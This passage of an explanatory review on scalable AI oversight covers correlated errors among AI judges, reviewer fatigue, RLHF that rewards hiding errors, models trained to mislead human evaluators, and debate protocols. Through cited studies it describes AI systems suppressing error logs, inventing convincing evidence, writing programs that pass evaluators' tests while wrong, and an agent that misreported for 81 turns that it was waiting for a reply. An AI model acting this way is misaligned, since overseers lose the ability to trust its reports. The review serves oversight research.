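Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If four models all give a plan 10, it may be worth 10, or it may be worth −50 with all four overrating it by 60. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence or a further assumption can distinguish them.

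Models can share an error even if they are flexible enough to represent the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained several neural networks on data from a curve that was hard to learn in one region. All of them smoothed over the difficult part in much the same way. They disagreed little there, although their predictions were wrong, and their estimates of random noise in the data included part of this error. An overseer who relied on these estimates would conclude that the region needed no more human judgements.

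A study of blood clotting shows how misleading the resulting confidence can be. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) describes software that fits many versions of a scientific model to the same data. In one test, its developers generated data with six constants changed by up to 30% but kept the old values in the model. The fitted versions still followed the training data closely, because other parameters made up for the mistake. But the ranges that should have contained the true curve at 95% of time points contained it at only 31% to 48%.

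### How much differently built models help

If the models are too similar, designers could build them in different ways. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with reward models for chatbots. Groups of models that had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, did better than groups that differed only in the final stage, and both did better than single models. But chatbots could still exploit some errors shared by every model in a group. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit. A model that learned to solve maths problems from the verdicts of several evaluators improved at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the scores the evaluators gave it kept rising.

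A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much a group of judges is worth. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group is as good as

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these shared failures involved seeing a contradiction where there was none. A person who reviewed only the items on which the judges disagreed would miss every case where all nine gave the same wrong answer.

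Using better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are more accurate or share a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggests that switching to a different architecture may not restore enough variety. Both studies used older models than those now in use, and neither shows that the trend must continue. A designer should still measure how often the chosen models fail together instead of assuming that differently named models make different errors.

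Adding models still helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab compared groups of five AI judges with single judges at picking the best of 32 answers to maths problems. The groups overrated their chosen answers less and picked correct answers slightly more often. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did not clearly pick better answers than a simple average. The test was narrow, since the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

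### Random review and outside critics

Random review can find an error that every model shares, because no model chooses the sample. Suppose the manager gives 80 of her 100 daily reviews to the highest-scoring plans and 20 to a random sample of the rest. If a good score spreads the four harmful plans evenly over the top 100, she sees about 3.2 of them a day instead of 4. If the score misses harmful plans, she sees one about every 100 days instead of never. That is slow, but one recognised case can be enough for the designers to correct the score or search for similar plans. If she recognises only half of the harmful plans she sees, the average wait doubles to 200 days.

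Random sampling is also a useful baseline for judging whether a more sophisticated rule is worth using. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement among reward models to decide which text summaries people should compare. On real human data, this did not significantly improve on random selection, probably because the disagreement was only weakly related to the models' actual errors.

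Human judgements can provide the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab call for, but proving that a shared error is small takes far more of them than finding one example. In one of their tests, 80 pairs of answers gave a limit on the error that was mathematically valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. Judges are also sometimes wrong, and their random mistakes look exactly like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside judges whose mistakes are unrelated, which might rule out two nurses with the same training.

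People outside the system can also propose cases that no model would rank highly. A resident's daughter might ask what happens when her father presses the button and nobody comes. The buttons work in that case and the number of presses is normal, so all three value models may score it similarly, and a random sample may take months to include it. Her question also suggests a measure the models lack, which is whether anyone answers.

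The evidence for outside critics is mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.77 between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the correlation within groups of people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the earlier formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Forecasting differs from criticising a plan, though. People who work together also often overlook the same things, so the nursing home would learn more from a relative, a night nurse and the engineer who maintains the call system than from three managers.

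### Spending limited attention

An overseer who reviews several kinds of decision also has to divide her time among them, usually before she knows where the AI is unreliable. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this for companies that use AI to predict people's answers and then check some predictions against real ones. If the company knew how hard each task was, it should give each a number of human answers in proportion to

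√(w × A / c)

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of one answer and A is the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. If one task has ten times the unexplained variation of another but is otherwise the same, it should get about three times as many answers.

A is unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates it while spending the budget. After each answer, it updates its estimate of A for that task and adds a margin that is larger for tasks with few answers. It then buys the next answer for the task with the greatest estimated reduction in error for the cost. In simulations, the algorithm matched the accuracy of dividing the budget equally with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%. The benefit is larger when tasks differ more in importance, cost and difficulty.

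The algorithm minimises average error, which is a different aim from finding rare harm. Suppose people are almost evenly split over whether the home's menus are acceptable, and the AI cannot predict their answers, so A is 0.24. Suppose also that 5 in 10,000 maintenance plans are harmful, and the AI always predicts that they are fine, so A is about 0.0005. With equal weights and costs, the rule gives menus about 22 times as many reviews as maintenance. To divide the reviews equally, the home would have to treat maintenance as 480 times as important. That may be reasonable if the harm is a resident's death, but the home has to set the weight itself because the algorithm does not learn it.

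Reviewing more cases can also make the reviewer less accurate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. An automatic scorer rates the risk of 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. She makes no mistakes until she has completed a set number of reviews, called her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

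| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to send her for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than leaving about a third unreviewed. This result comes from a simulation with no real reviewers, and it follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. Turan points out that only a study of people could show how quickly they tire, and that even fresh reviewers make mistakes, so real results could be worse.

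The labels are uncertain too. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. When three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same 125 actions, they agreed only moderately. The cautious persona labelled 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. A score that ranks actions by risk therefore also reflects someone's view of which risks are acceptable.

In Turan's model, extra reviews do harm only when they come before a dangerous action in the queue, because a tired reviewer still catches more than no reviewer. If the nursing home collected each day's plans and the manager read the riskiest first, adding safer plans at the end could not tire her before she reached the riskier ones. Sorting helps only as far as the risk score is accurate, since a score that missed the harm in some plans would put them last, when she is most tired. A coding agent's commands usually arrive one at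 a time and need an immediate answer, so nobody can sort them. The reviewer then stays alert only if the system sends her fewer commands.

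## Plans whose consequences people cannot trace

Even a rested reviewer with the right plan in front of her may be unable to judge it, for at least four reasons.

| Why she cannot judge the plan | Example | What would let her judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the outcome is out of sight | A simulated robot hand stops between the camera and a ball, and people watching the video think it has grasped the ball. | A second camera |
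| The chain of steps is too long | A year of changes to rotas, suppliers and contracts leaves the nursing home's call system broken. | More time, or help with connecting the steps |
| The effects come too late | The home stops training night nurses, which saves money every month but leaves it without experienced staff in five years. | A reliable forecast, or a five-year wait |
| She lacks the concepts | The AI justifies a new rule for drug doses with a mathematical proof that she cannot follow. | Training, or an expert she trusts |

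The robot hand comes from a real experiment. Lang and Forré (2025) recall in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that people watching videos of the hand sometimes rewarded it for grasps that had not happened. Similarly, users believed Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking chatbot because they could not see its failures.

The remedy depends on why people cannot trace a plan's consequences. A second camera would not help anyone follow a proof, and the video would fool a mathematician as easily as anyone else. Several reasons can also apply to the same plan. The year of changes, for example, is long, and its effects appear only after the manager has approved most of the steps.

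Long chains of steps are hard to judge partly because an error and its visible effects can be far apart. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

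One example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looks reasonable to a reader who missed the renaming. A language model annotated the 95 runs, and nobody tested human readers on them, so the figures show where the evidence was but don't measure how often a person would have found it.

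### Judgements that nobody can check

More time or a second camera can help people trace the consequences of some plans. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls facts that remain out of reach "inaccessible information". By his definition, a fact is inaccessible if people cannot access it in either of two ways. The first is to check it directly at least once during training, perhaps with the help of other facts they have already established. The second is to train an AI on questions whose answers they can check, and find that it also correctly answers a question about the fact without any training on that question.

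For example, the nursing home's AI might predict how often a resident will press her button tomorrow, and the staff can then check the prediction. An AI that has learned to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly, although Christiano is unsure how far this generalises. It is harder to find out whether the resident is content. The AI may have a good internal picture of her mood, because her mood helps predict what she will do. But training the AI to predict button presses doesn't teach it to describe that picture in words.

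Under this definition, an answer can count as accessible even though the manager has no good reason to rely on it, because people who cannot check an answer usually cannot tell whether the AI has generalised correctly either.

Developers might still train the AI on such questions by rewarding answers that sound plausible and agree with one another. An AI can get those rewards by reporting what it believes or by working out which answer the trainer would most like to hear. Suppose a trainer asks 100 questions and can check 90 of the answers. An honest AI and an AI that aims to please her both get these 90 right. For two of the other ten questions, the true answer sounds wrong to her. The honest AI therefore gets 98 approvals and the other gets 100, so training favours the AI that aims to please.

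A weak AI might do better by being honest, because it does not understand the trainer well enough to guess what she wants to hear. That advantage disappears as the AI learns more about people. Christiano adds that pleasing the trainer may also be simpler to learn. The AI only has to replace each question with "what answer would she approve of?", whereas an honest AI has to learn how to translate its internal picture into words. He sees several possible approaches but no obvious solution.

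Avoiding such judgements altogether also has a drawback. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by running quick experiments on things it can easily measure. It would use up whatever it did not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. An AI whose goal is easy to measure might not have this handicap, and could outcompete AIs that serve people's less measurable interests.

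### When training rewards what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of what RLHF teaches an AI when evaluators see only part of its behaviour. In their model, a person compares episodes of the AI's work. From what she observes, she forms a belief about what happened, and she scores each episode by its average value under that belief. If s is the true episode, o is what she sees of it, B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to another episode s′, and G is the true value of an episode, then

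believed value of s = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Standard RLHF treats these scores as the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF favours the policy with the highest average believed value, given unlimited comparisons and provided the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

Their main example is an AI that installs software while the evaluator reads the log file. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further 1.

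If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, the AI either stopped after the driver, which is worth 1, or hid a failed CUDA installation, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An evaluator who considers both equally likely scores this log at −2. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log whether or not the AI suppresses errors, and the total is then 11. If a failed installation appears in the log, the total is −4.

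The table compares the AI's options in two situations. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA. In the first situation, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and her suspicion is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and her suspicion is 90%.

| What the AI does | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Believed value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Believed value |
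|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the AI should try it and log any errors. RLHF teaches it to hide them instead, because the evaluator scores a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the AI's policy leads the evaluator to overestimate its work more on average and to assign it a higher value. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone.

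If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the AI should stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious evaluator would take the missing log output as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF teaches the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which the AI lowers the true value of its work so that the evaluator underestimates that work less. In the nursing home, a distrustful manager's AI might have nurses spend their shifts documenting care instead of giving it.

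More suspicion therefore helps only in some cases. With these values, the AI no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6. If the installation succeeds more than a third of the time, the AI then does the right thing. If it succeeds sometimes, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion works, because the AI hides its errors below 5/6 and makes the pointless attempt openly above it. Lang and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal and rejects one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

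The problem arises because the evaluator's beliefs do not adjust to the AI's policy. Once the AI always suppresses errors, every log without a message about CUDA comes from a hidden failure. An evaluator who knew this would score such a log −5, and hiding errors would average 3, less than the 3.5 for logging them. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between believed and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic.

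### How often people approve wrong answers

Lang and colleagues simulated their evaluators, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. In the reading task, a language model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

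Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF. They trained the reading model on either human judgements of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
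|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row of the table, recognition of wrong answers fell from 59% to 35%. With full coverage and no false vetoes, such a drop would cut the gain from waiting in the earlier example from 2.95 to about 1.75. These evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, right and wrong, which is more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

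Lack of effort does not explain the result. The evaluators did not know which model had written an answer, spent about as long on each model's answers, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. RLHF does not always have this effect. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models improved, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

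The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though some failed more of the full test set than the untrained model's programs did. They were also more complicated and had fewer of the obvious mistakes people check for first. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The evaluators could see all of these programs and arguments, so RLHF had made the answers harder to judge without hiding any more of them.

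The models were small and are several generations old, the tasks were narrow, and the time limits were strict. Only ten people judged programs, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would miss errors by current systems, which make fewer mistakes on such tasks but may make ones that are harder to spot. However, the experiment shows that ordinary-looking feedback can make an AI more convincing without making it more accurate.

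### Supervising coding agents

More recently, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied people who supervise agents over many steps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers found agents' code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

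That shortcut is reasonable if the tests cover everything that matters and the agent has not learned to pass them without solving the problem. The model in an experiment by Wen and colleagues did learn to do this, writing incorrect programs that passed people's tests. A developer who sees only that the tests passed is in much the same position as an evaluator reading a log from which the AI has removed the errors.

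To measure how much people depend on tests, researchers need defects that the tests miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent to write Python functions. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that the supplied tests exposed, and some had a silent defect, which the tests missed. Participants could also look for silent defects by reading and editing the code, running it on their own inputs and questioning the agent. Comparing the three conditions separates the ability to judge code from the ability to read a test report.

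Trustworthy test results seem to help, at least for AI reviewers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that five of six reviewers caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones when they saw official test results. Those results are not available in real use.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that, besides reviewing finished code, the developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it and watched it as it worked. A developer who forbids an agent to touch the production database does not need to trace what each later command would do to the data. The rule protects only against harms somebody has thought of, but it is much easier to judge than a thousand lines of code. The interviews describe what experienced developers do and were not designed to measure how many errors each practice prevents.

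### Working out what the evaluator had in mind

If developers knew what the manager believed when she approved a plan, they could treat her approval as approval of the plan she thought she was getting. Lang and Forré develop this idea. If the robot hand stops in front of the ball and people praise it because they think it has grasped the ball, the AI should learn that grasping the ball is good, not that stopping in front of it is.

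The model describes each outcome by a list of features, such as the money a plan saves or whether residents can call for help. A person's values give each feature a weight. The true value of a plan is the weighted sum of its actual features, and her feedback is the same sum for the features she believes it has. A human belief model specifies the features, how strongly each outcome has them, how strongly she believes they are present in each thing she sees, and any limits on what her weights could be.

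For example, suppose the manager values every €1,000 saved at 1 and the loss of the call system at −50. She scores three plans.

| Plan | What it does | What she believes it does | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper food supplier | Saves €10,000 | Saves €10,000 | +10 |
| Remove the call buttons | Saves €10,000, call system lost | Saves €10,000, call system lost | −40 |
| Year of changes | Saves €30,000, call system lost | Saves €30,000 | +30 |

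An AI that took her scores at face value would carry out the year of changes. An AI that knew what she believed would infer from her score for the food supplier that €1,000 is worth 1 to her, and from her score for the call buttons, whose consequences she could trace, that losing the call system is worth −50. It could then calculate that the year of changes, whose consequences she could not trace, is worth 30 − 50 = −20 to her, although she had approved it.

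If nobody had shown her the plan to remove the buttons, the AI could not tell from her scores whether losing the call system was worth −50 or +50. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the differences between value functions that fit the same feedback. The ambiguity disappears if every outcome's true list of features is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believed she was judging. Here, the true list for the year of changes equals twice the list for the food supplier plus the list for removing the buttons, so the year's value is 2 × 10 − 40 = −20. Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can also remove the ambiguity, even if her feedback alone would not.

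Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. If an evaluator never notices a security hole in any of the code she judges, an AI could conclude from her feedback that she likes security holes. If she recognises a hole in another piece of code, the AI can infer her values correctly even though she still misjudges the earlier code, as long as it knows that she missed the hole there.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is not always enough. In the log-file example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the AI suppressed errors. Her feedback therefore determines only an average of the values of these two outcomes, and an AI could assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors and still be consistent with that feedback. Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. It found the best policy in three,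 though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI still learned to hide errors.

### Using a belief model that is only rich enough

Developers will rarely know exactly how an evaluator thinks. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace hers. They say the substitute covers the true model if, for any values the true model allows, the substitute also allows values that assign the same true value to every outcome and produce the same feedback for everything she sees.

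Suppose the manager thinks in terms of "safety", while the developers' model has separate features for working buttons and staff who answer calls. Their model covers hers if her idea of safety is a fixed weighted sum of those two features, both in what plans actually do and in what she believes they do. If the developers' model also leaves no ambiguity, they can fit it to her feedback and get the right values without finding out that she thinks in terms of safety.

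A richer model is more likely to cover the manager's but requires more varied feedback. One judgement about safety might be enough under her own model, whereas under the richer one the developers would have to see how she judges plans that affect the buttons and the staff differently. In general, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

Lang and Forré suggest building such models from foundation models, large AI models trained on broad collections of data. The internal features of a foundation model may be rich enough that weighted sums of them can express human concepts. Their proposal is preliminary and their paper is theoretical, so neither is evidence that the method works on real evaluators.

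The method also depends heavily on an accurate belief model. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. But it is a large error to assume that the manager understood a plan when she did not. Suppose the developers have only her scores for the food supplier and the year of changes. If they know that she missed the loss of the call system, they learn nothing about how much it matters to her, but if they assume that she noticed it, they conclude that it does not matter to her at all.

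Someone or something must also predict that the year of changes will break the call system. If the AI predicts this, developers can combine its forecast with the manager's values, although getting the AI to report that forecast is a separate problem. If the AI doesn't predict it, it will score the plan at +30, as the manager did. If the developers' features leave out whether residents can call for help, their model does not cover everything she values, and the structural error remains.

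The approach is most promising for harms that the manager would recognise in a simpler plan. She can judge the loss of the call system when she reads about it on a single page, so the AI can apply that judgement to a year of contracts. The AI has much less evidence to work from when she lacks the concepts to understand an outcome in any plan, because none of her feedback concerns that outcome.

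## Breaking a plan into parts that people can check

The nursing home's manager approved the year of changes because she could not work out what they would lead to. She would have rejected the result if someone had described it on a single page. Decomposition is meant to prevent this by splitting a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person can make. If the AI has to justify the year of changes one small claim at a time, the manager may need to recognise only one false claim to stop the plan.

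### Three methods from 2018

In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI answer them, and combines the answers. The manager, for example, might ask separately who maintains the call system in each month, who answers calls on each shift, and which contracts run out. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer in one step. The person uses the improved AI to help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

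Recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, divides up the work of judging an answer rather than the work of producing it. Developers first train AIs on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a contract. Those AIs then help people judge a harder task, such as drawing up a rota, and developers train the next AI on these assisted judgements. That AI can in turn help people judge a plan for the whole year.

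In debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides which wins the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes the step that calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version differs from it. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

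### Ten rounds to a single claim

Suppose the year of changes has 1,024 steps. Judging each step alone would not help the manager, because every step looks sensible. The AI defending the plan therefore has to describe the state of the call system after each step, including who maintains it and who answers calls. This produces 1,024 claims, one for each step, that the step turns the state before it into the state after it. Staff can see that the first state is described correctly, and the last state is described as one in which the call system works. If the plan will break the system, at least one of the claims must be false.

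The critic starts with the description after step 512. If that description is wrong, one of the first 512 steps contains a false claim, and if it is right, one of the last 512 does. The critic names the half to examine, then repeats the check at its midpoint, halving the range each time. If the false claim concerns step 307, the dispute narrows to steps 1–512, then 257–512, then 257–384, and after ten rounds only step 307 is left. That step ends a contract with a lift company, and the defender claims that ending it does not affect the call system. The manager reads that one contract and finds that the lift company also serviced the call system.

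She has judged one claim instead of 1,024. Checking them all would take longer and could also lead her to reject a sound plan. If she mistakenly rejects one true claim in a hundred, a sound plan would pass all 1,024 checks only about three times in 100,000.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse this trade-off for a person who questions a single AI. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. They derive conditions under which several small checks keep both kinds of error below a chosen limit while one large check with the same total effort does not. The small checks must be easy enough to make up for the smaller effort spent on each. They assumed how hard each check is and did not test people. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument.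 The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Debate avoids most of these checks only if the critic can tell whether the description at each midpoint is right. If one claim is false and the critic picks halves at random, it will reach that claim in one debate out of 1,024.

### When nobody can find the false claim

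Now suppose that a plan will work only if 1,024 claims about suppliers, staff and contracts are all true, and that neither AI can tell whether any of them is. Each claim has a 0.1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that they are all true is 0.999^1,024, or about 36%, so the plan has about a 64% chance of failing. But any claim the critic challenges has a 99.9% chance of being true, so the critic would lose 999 in 1,000 debates about plans like this one, even though most of those plans would fail.

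This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest defender can create it on purpose by splitting an easy question into hard ones. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. A defender who claims that the number is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into intervals and assert that no interval contains a factor. Both AIs know that one of these assertions is false, but to identify it, the critic would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

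According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids the problem by making the defender write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. This gives up much of what made debate attractive. The programmer in the earlier example would have to document how and why every piece of code works, including the parts that nobody disputes.

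### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first presented prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but does not have to find a false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. In the last round, a person judges a claim directly.

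In every round, the prover earns

weight × direction × (outcome − estimate)

The estimate is the probability that the estimator has given to the claim. The direction is +1 if the prover calls the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. In the last round, the outcome is the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws it at random from the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims, so the prover can gain from inconsistencies. Suppose the estimator gives a plan a 36% chance of being sound, but then gives each half an independent 90% chance. The halves imply 81%, so a prover that called 36% too low earns 0.45 times the weight on average.

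For the plan with 1,024 uncertain claims, the estimator can give a 36% probability that the whole plan is correct, 60% for each half, and so on down to 99.9% for a single claim. These estimates are consistent with each other. The prover does not know which of them are wrong, so on average it gains nothing by disputing them, and the estimator no longer loses just because it cannot locate the error.

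But the same answers could defeat an honest prover. Even if all 1,024 claims are true and the prover knows it, the estimator can answer 99.9% for each. Together those answers imply that the plan will probably fail, yet the prover gains only 0.001 by correcting any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide. When ρ is low, small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

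| What the conclusion depends on | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| All of 1,024 claims must hold | 1,024 |
| Most of 99 studies must support a drug, and 50 do | 50 |
| Most of 99 studies must support a drug, and 66 do | about 4 |
| Two of three safeguards must work, and all three do | 1.5 |
| One of three safeguards must work, and all three do | 1 |

Splitting the 1,024 claims into halves reduces ρ to 2 in each round, but over ten rounds the factors multiply to 1,024 again.

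### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantees cover yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whichever it is, has a written justification that people could in principle verify piece by piece. With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable decomposition earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. For any prover, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings below

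(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. Training for high earnings therefore favours correct answers.

The second guarantee does not require stability. A prover with only unstable arguments loses even when it is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. An overseer would reject some good plans but would not accept more bad ones.

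The amount of computation the estimator needs depends heavily on the type of argument. With six levels and two of three safeguards required at each, an honest prover earns at least about 0.06. With ten levels of halving, that minimum is 0.0005. To separate honest provers from dishonest ones, η must be smaller than these amounts. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which contributes a factor of about 300 in the first case and four million in the second. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method suits arguments that split into two or three parts at a time. The estimator may need less computation than the bound allows.

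The theorem has two more limits. It applies to averages over many questions, so the prover can still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. The estimator's strategy also depends on the prover's, so developers would have to train the estimator to respond to whatever the prover has learned.

### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both of these limits for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the first AI splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the second AI shows that the argument is too sensitive, meaning its ρ exceeds an agreed value, the first AI loses at once. Otherwise, the second AI picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

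Suppose the first AI says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, when in truth most do not. At least 17 of the 66 claims must then be false, so a claim picked at random has at least about a one-in-four chance of being false. Eleven independent picks will include at least one false claim at least about 96% of the time, so the second AI does not need to know which studies are flawed. If the first AI says that only 50 studies support the drug, a single false claim would overturn the conclusion, and the second AI can object that the argument is too sensitive to single errors.

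Li and colleagues prove that if the first answer is wrong, each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing the error, whatever the first AI does. Honesty is each AI's best strategy on every question, however the other AI behaves. The chance of exposing an error can be small, so an overseer has to repeat the debate.

| Structure of the argument | Basic claims | Debates for a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion |
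|---|---|---|
| Every claim must hold, ten rounds of halving | 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| Two of three must hold at each of six levels, and the first AI says that all do | 729 | 33 |

In the first row, the manager would do better to read all 1,024 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if asking the human judge is the only way to learn whether a basic claim is true, since the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^d. The proof does not cover a critic that can find the flaw by itself, like the one that traced the lift contract, and Li and colleagues suggest the critic's own abilities as one possible way past the limit.

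The comparison gives overseers a reason to prefer plans with backups. If residents can reach help by button, phone or hourly visits, and any one of these is enough, overseers can easily check the argument for the plan's safety by sampling. Sampling does not help much if the plan instead depends on a thousand contracts that must all hold.

### Accurate reports that carry extra information

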